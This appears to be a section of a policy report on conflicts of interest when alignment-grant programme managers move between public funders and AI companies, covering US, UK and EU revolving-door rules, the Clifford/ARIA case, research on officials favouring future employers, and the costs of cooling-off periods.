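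Others think governments can't oversee or study AI without people who have built it. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in institutions like CAISI. That is hard to reconcile with rejecting a qualified researcher because of where they last worked, though it doesn't require anyone to hire from companies. The same story, carried by ABC News, reports that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Supporters can take this request as a sign that companies want a competent tester, while critics can suspect that companies expect friendly treatment.

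A complete ban on hiring former company staff would be a mistake for an alignment funder. By the estimates in the first section, AI companies employ between 15% and about 40% of the people who work on technical AI safety, and probably a larger share of those who have worked with the most capable models. A ban would also do little about the influence that worries Whittaker, because the remaining academics may rely on the same companies for computing power.

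Critics are right, though, that selling shares isn't enough. A manager who has just come from an AI company should work alongside someone with a different background, who needs some independent power. For example, the funder could let a theorist who has never worked at an AI company spend a fifth of the budget on good proposals that the manager has turned down.

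## Conflicts of interest when staff leave for AI companies or hold two posts

A programme manager who has sold all their company shares may still hope to work for an AI company when their term ends. While in office, they may do favours for a company that might hire them, such as turning down a proposal to expose flaws in its models. They may also take inside knowledge to the new job.

At a research funder, most of that knowledge consists of other people's ideas. A manager may read hundreds of unpublished proposals, including rejected ones that the applicants still hope to pursue. A university group might need a grant and eighteen months to test a new way to detect deception, while a company with its own models and computing power could test it in weeks. If several companies apply for funding or lend models to applicants, the manager may also learn about the research plans of a future employer's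 rivals.

### The American rules

Section 207 of Title 18 of the US Code lets officials leave to join an AI company but limits how they may deal with the government on the company's behalf. A former programme manager who worked personally and substantially on a grant can never contact the government on someone else's behalf to influence that grant. The ban lasts two years for grants that were merely under their official responsibility during their last year in government.

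Senior officials also can't lobby their old agency on any subject for a year after leaving. In 2026 this rule applies to officials whose basic pay, excluding additions for local costs, is at least about $197,000. It therefore doesn't cover anyone on the General Schedule, but it could cover DARPA's best-paid programme managers.

None of this does much to protect applicants' ideas, because section 207 generally allows former officials to advise a company behind the scenes. Other laws protect trade secrets, but a rejected applicant would struggle to prove that a company's experiment came from their proposal.

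Under procurement law, someone who served as programme manager on a contract worth more than $10 million can't accept pay from the contractor for a year afterwards. The ban doesn't cover grants, so a funder's choice between a contract and a grant can determine whether its programme manager may take a job with the recipient.

The rules on job-hunting do more to prevent favours to future employers. Federal officials must stand aside from matters that affect an organisation's finances once they start seeking a job there. Sending a CV counts as seeking a job, and so does any reply to a recruiter other than a refusal, even a request to talk again in a few months. The duty normally ends when either side rules out the job, or after two months if nobody responds to an unsolicited CV.

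Some agencies add their own restrictions, which can make recruitment harder. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used to require former staff to get clearance before working on certain matters. The FTC's *Rules of Practice* (2026) abolished that requirement, partly because it had discouraged economists and technologists who faced nothing similar elsewhere in government. Section 207 still applies to former FTC staff.

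EU staff, including those at the AI Office, must tell their institution about any new job within two years of leaving. The institution can forbid a job related to their last three years of work if it conflicts with the institution's legitimate interests.

### The British rules

Britain's Business Appointment Rules can delay a new job, restrict it or lead the government to judge it unsuitable. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior cases until it closed on 13 October 2025 (ACOBA, 2025). Former ministers now apply to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, and the most senior officials apply to the Civil Service Commission.

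A programme manager's own department would probably decide their case, since departments handle everyone below director general. Under the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, the Commission advises only on directors general and above, who must apply for approval of every new job for two years after leaving. The rules cover directors and deputy directors for two years and more junior staff for one, or exceptionally two. Officials in these grades need to apply only in certain circumstances, such as when they have dealt with the new employer in the past two years or seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors. Almost any alignment programme manager joining an AI company would meet one of these conditions.

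The manager can't accept the job until the department approves it. The Cabinet Office tells departments that they may judge a job unsuitable if the official has seen commercial secrets that no condition or waiting period could protect. It also treats a return to a former profession as a reason for leniency. That leniency makes sense when the concern is influence over government, but a returning alignment researcher is the person who could make best use of another group's ideas.

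Departments publish summaries of their decisions on deputy directors and directors but not on more junior staff, so outsiders wouldn't normally learn what conditions a programme manager was given. The Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025) promised audits of these lower-level decisions from 2026. ARIA's programme directors aren't civil servants, so the rules don't cover them, and ARIA would have to write any similar limits into its contracts.

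The rules may change again. Pat McFadden, the minister who announced ACOBA's closure, thought the old system was slow and put people off government jobs (Civil Service World, *Revolving-doors shakeup*). The Civil Service Commission began its own review in April 2026 (Markson, 2026, *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules*). Its head, Gisela Stuart, wants recruits to know when they join what the government will expect of them when they leave. Others want tougher enforcement, and the Ethics and Integrity Commission called for stronger rules in July 2026 (Allott, 2026, *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*).

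### Conditions on moves to Anthropic

Two moves to Anthropic illustrate the conditions that apply to people leaving the top of government. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Rishi Sunak covers the former prime minister's job as a paid adviser, and he said he would give his earnings from it to charity. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff, covers a post in external affairs.

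| | Sunak | Booth-Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Part-time senior adviser | Full-time, external affairs |
| Time since leaving office | 14 months | Over 11 months |
| Confidential government information | Can never use it | Can never use it |
| Lobbying the UK government | Banned | Banned |
| Other contact with the UK government for Anthropic | Can't initiate it | None, unless the government initiates it |
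| Advice on government bids and contracts | Banned | Banned |
| Subject limits | Only strategy, economics and geopolitics, where these don't conflict with his time in office | Nothing on policies he was specifically involved in, or for clients he knew through his job |
| Contacts in other governments and organisations | No separate condition | Can't lobby those he made in office to win business |

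The ban on using confidential information is permanent, but the other conditions lasted two years from the day each man left office. They so expired in July 2026, about nine months after ACOBA published Sunak's letter. Anthropic promised in writing to respect both sets of conditions and to use other staff for lobbying.

Neither man was a research official. The permanent ban on using confidential information is the condition most relevant to a programme manager, and the hardest to check. It is hard to tell whether a researcher got the idea for an experiment from a grant application or came up with it independently.

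One closer comparison is the head of AI engineering at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department at the time. He left on 1 December 2025 and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day. DSIT listed no waiting period or specific lobbying ban. It required him to protect confidential information, stay out of commercial discussions that might involve Anthropic while still in government, and check the rules before accepting any other job.

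A deputy director for international AI policy joined Anthropic 18 days after leaving her department. She had to avoid contact with the UK government for three months and faced limits on lobbying for a year. The department also removed her from live policy discussions before she left. In early 2026, four more officials moved to other kinds of organisation after gaps of 5 to 18 days, according to DSIT (2026).

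A British candidate can therefore reasonably expect little or no waiting period, though none of these jobs appears to have involved reading grant applications. A department that wants to treat a programme manager more strictly needs to tell them before they join.

### Matt Clifford's two posts

Matt Clifford's case was different because he planned to work for an AI company while still leading ARIA, a public research agency he had chaired since July 2022. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told parliament in a letter that officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. In August, officials agreed a plan under which Clifford would stand aside from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and the company would not receive ARIA's information. The department's most senior official approved the plan.

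The job became public on 2 September. The Stack reported that Clifford would lead Anthropic's work with governments outside North America, as part of a 70-person policy and global affairs team. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* describes the role as full-time.

The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, citing the news site Sifted, reports that ARIA was also a customer of Anthropic and had commercial licences with it and other AI providers. Anthropic said that Clifford took no part in the licensing discussions and couldn't see them. ARIA's executives handled them with help from outside lawyers, behind an "ethical wall" that kept the information from him.

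On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, objected to what she called a "clear conflict of interest". In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked the AI minister four questions about ARIA:

- How had the government protected confidence in ARIA's independence?
- What assessment had it made before letting Clifford keep both posts?
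- What would stop him from sharing valuable information obtained through ARIA's funding and oversight?
- Would it ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal?

Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September, saying he didn't want the Anthropic job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. The business secretary asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, and he agreed. Also on 7 September, a second committee, the Business and Trade Committee, sent six questions in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), including whether the government would publish its assessment and review its rules on moves to technology companies.

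McDonald replied to Onwurah for the government on 18 September and set out stricter safeguards for Clifford's last weeks, including a ban on any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic. Clifford also had to stand aside from decisions about the wider AI sector that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic. ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald had asked officials to consider how to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts. He didn't include the original assessment in his letter or answer Onwurah's question about whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal.

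The committees asked ten questions about ARIA and Clifford, but none was about when his talks with Anthropic had begun. The date matters for the risk of favours, because he could have handled ARIA business while hoping for a job there without anyone at the agency knowing. There is no evidence that he acted improperly, and nobody has accused him of doing so.

Under the original plan, Clifford would have led a British public body while representing Anthropic to governments, including Britain's. Recusal from ARIA's decisions couldn't have removed that conflict. He could, however, have stood aside from matters involving Anthropic without disrupting much of ARIA's work, because the agency's programme directors choose its grants, not the chair.

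A programme manager in the same position would have a much weaker case. The wider recusal Clifford accepted in September would bar someone choosing alignment grants from most of their work, since many of those grants could affect AI companies. A funder can let a programme manager keep a university post, with the recusals described earlier, but it shouldn't let one work for an AI company at the same time.

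### Whether officials favour future employers

The clearest evidence that officials favour future employers comes from patents. Examiners at the US patent office decide applications largely on their own, and some later join the law firms that file them. A 2018 working paper by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted between 10 and 20% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms.

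Familiarity could explain part of that, since an examiner may understand a regular applicant's work better. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore also looked at firms that an examiner might have wanted to join but never did, using the location of the examiner's university to guess where they would like to live. Examiners were more generous to those firms too, especially in years when the firms were hiring. The extra patents later received fewer citations, which suggests they were weaker.

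Securities lawyers seem to behave differently. In a 2015 study, Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured how tough each outcome was, for example by the damages collected and whether the case named the company's chief executive. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had achieved tougher outcomes on average, perhaps because winning a hard case showed employers their skill. The researchers couldn't rule out leniency in some groups, such as lawyers who went to firms that specialise in defending clients against the Commission.

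A programme manager who hopes to join an AI company has reasons both to do the job well and to favour the company. AI companies want people with research taste, so awarding an excellent set of grants may be the manager's best way to get hired. But a rejected proposal is much less visible than a lost court case. A manager who turns down one project among 50 applications because it would be awkward for the company takes little risk, much like a patent examiner who approves one weak application. Rejections therefore deserve more scrutiny than awards.

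Most evidence about AI officials concerns where they go after government, not how they behaved in office. In October 2026 Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* examined 27 former US chief AI officers and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers instead of redirecting them. If alignment researchers behave similarly, many of those recruited from companies will want to return, and a long ban on returning would deter them from joining government. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, has counted over 100 former senior Biden administration staff who went to companies in the AI industry. This count shows that the route is well used, but not whether anyone did favours before leaving.

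### What a cooling-off period costs

Suppose a programme manager finishes a three-year term on £145,000, AISI's top ordinary salary, and has an offer of £315,000 from an AI company. The funder could let them start immediately or make them wait six or twelve months, with or without their government salary. The table excludes tax, pensions and shares, and assumes the company keeps the job open and the manager earns nothing else while waiting. The last column shows how much higher the government salary would have to be throughout the term to make up for the pay lost by waiting.

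| Waiting period | Manager's loss | Cost to the funder of pay during the wait | Extra salary needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Six months, unpaid | £157,500 | £0 | £52,500 |
| Six months, paid | £85,000 | £72,500 | £28,300 |
| Twelve months, unpaid | £315,000 | £0 | £105,000 |
| Twelve months, paid | £170,000 | £145,000 | £56,700 |

With no waiting period, the funder can leave its salary offer unchanged. A candidate who expected six months without pay would need £197,500 a year to be no worse off. If they expected a year without pay, they would need £250,000, more than AISI offered its next chief research officer. Many candidates would accept less than full compensation, but some would decline the job.

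Paying managers while they wait to join an AI company is usually a better use of money than raising the salary, because only those who leave for such a company would need the payment. If one in three did, a paid year would cost the funder an average of about £48,000 per appointment. A professor returning to a university wouldn't have to wait, so the waiting period needn't affect their offer.

British departments can pay former officials during a waiting period, but they must first try to find them other work and consult the Cabinet Office. One factor in deciding whether to pay is whether the official could reasonably have expected to wait. It isn't clear whether this expectation counts for or against payment, and a department might argue that someone who knew about the waiting period when they joined had already accepted it. The funder should therefore agree on both the payment and the length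 of the wait before the person takes the job.

Whether a wait is worth this much depends on how old the manager's information is. In the earlier example of a three-year term, the manager chooses projects by month 12 and leaves in month 36. The proposals are about two years old by then, so waiting another year would do little to protect them. The manager's more recent knowledge comes from quarterly reviews, where grant holders describe unpublished results. The conflict is more serious if the manager has just read a second round of proposals.

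ACOBA considered how old Gaven Smith's information was when Smith, a former head of technology at the intelligence agency GCHQ, joined the British firm Faculty AI. He had spent his last weeks as an official on leave. In its *Advice Letter* on the move, ACOBA measured the gap from his last day in the role and accepted just over eight months as enough. It still barred him from advising on the work of the UK's security and intelligence agencies.

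### Narrower limits

A funder can use the same approach by counting any waiting period from the last time the manager saw new proposals. It could stop showing them new proposals six months before the term ends. In the earlier example, the successor arrives in month 30 and could take over any new call then. The outgoing manager would spend the last six months supervising existing projects and writing handover notes, so the funder would get useful work during what would otherwise be a paid wait.

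Restricting a manager's access to information before they leave can be more effective than imposing a long waiting period afterwards. A funder in Britain or elsewhere could copy the American rule on job-hunting and require managers to report serious talks with a company as soon as the talks begin. The funder would then remove the manager's access to files about that company, its competitors and any project the company might want to copy. Managers may be reluctant to report talks that might not lead to a job, so the funder should keep these reports confidential and not treat them as resignations.

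Companies that apply for grants could put details of unreleased models in a separate annex. The programme manager often won't need it, and an outside specialist who doesn't work for an AI company could read it instead. The funder should also record who opens each file, so that it can tell which secrets a departing manager might know.

The manager could agree that, for six or twelve months after the move, they will not lead work on a short list of ideas from unpublished proposals. The funder would ask the affected applicants what to include and give the new employer only broad subject headings, since a detailed list would reveal the ideas. This would be much easier on the manager than a year out of work, but it is harder to enforce than a waiting period. If the list grew to cover most of alignment, it would amount to a ban on the job.

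An independent reviewer could check for favours by rereading the manager's decisions from the past two years that affected the new employer. In the earlier round of 50 applications, 15 were connected with the company, and proposals to study flaws in its models would add a few more. At an hour each, the review would take two or three days. The reviewer should start with good proposals that the manager rejected, and the funder could invite those applicants to apply again.

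These limits would usually make a separate waiting period unnecessary for a planned departure. But if a manager resigned just after reading a new round of proposals, the funder could require a paid wait of up to six months from the day they last had access. This would cost the funder at most £72,500 in salary, and it should mention the possibility in the offer letter.
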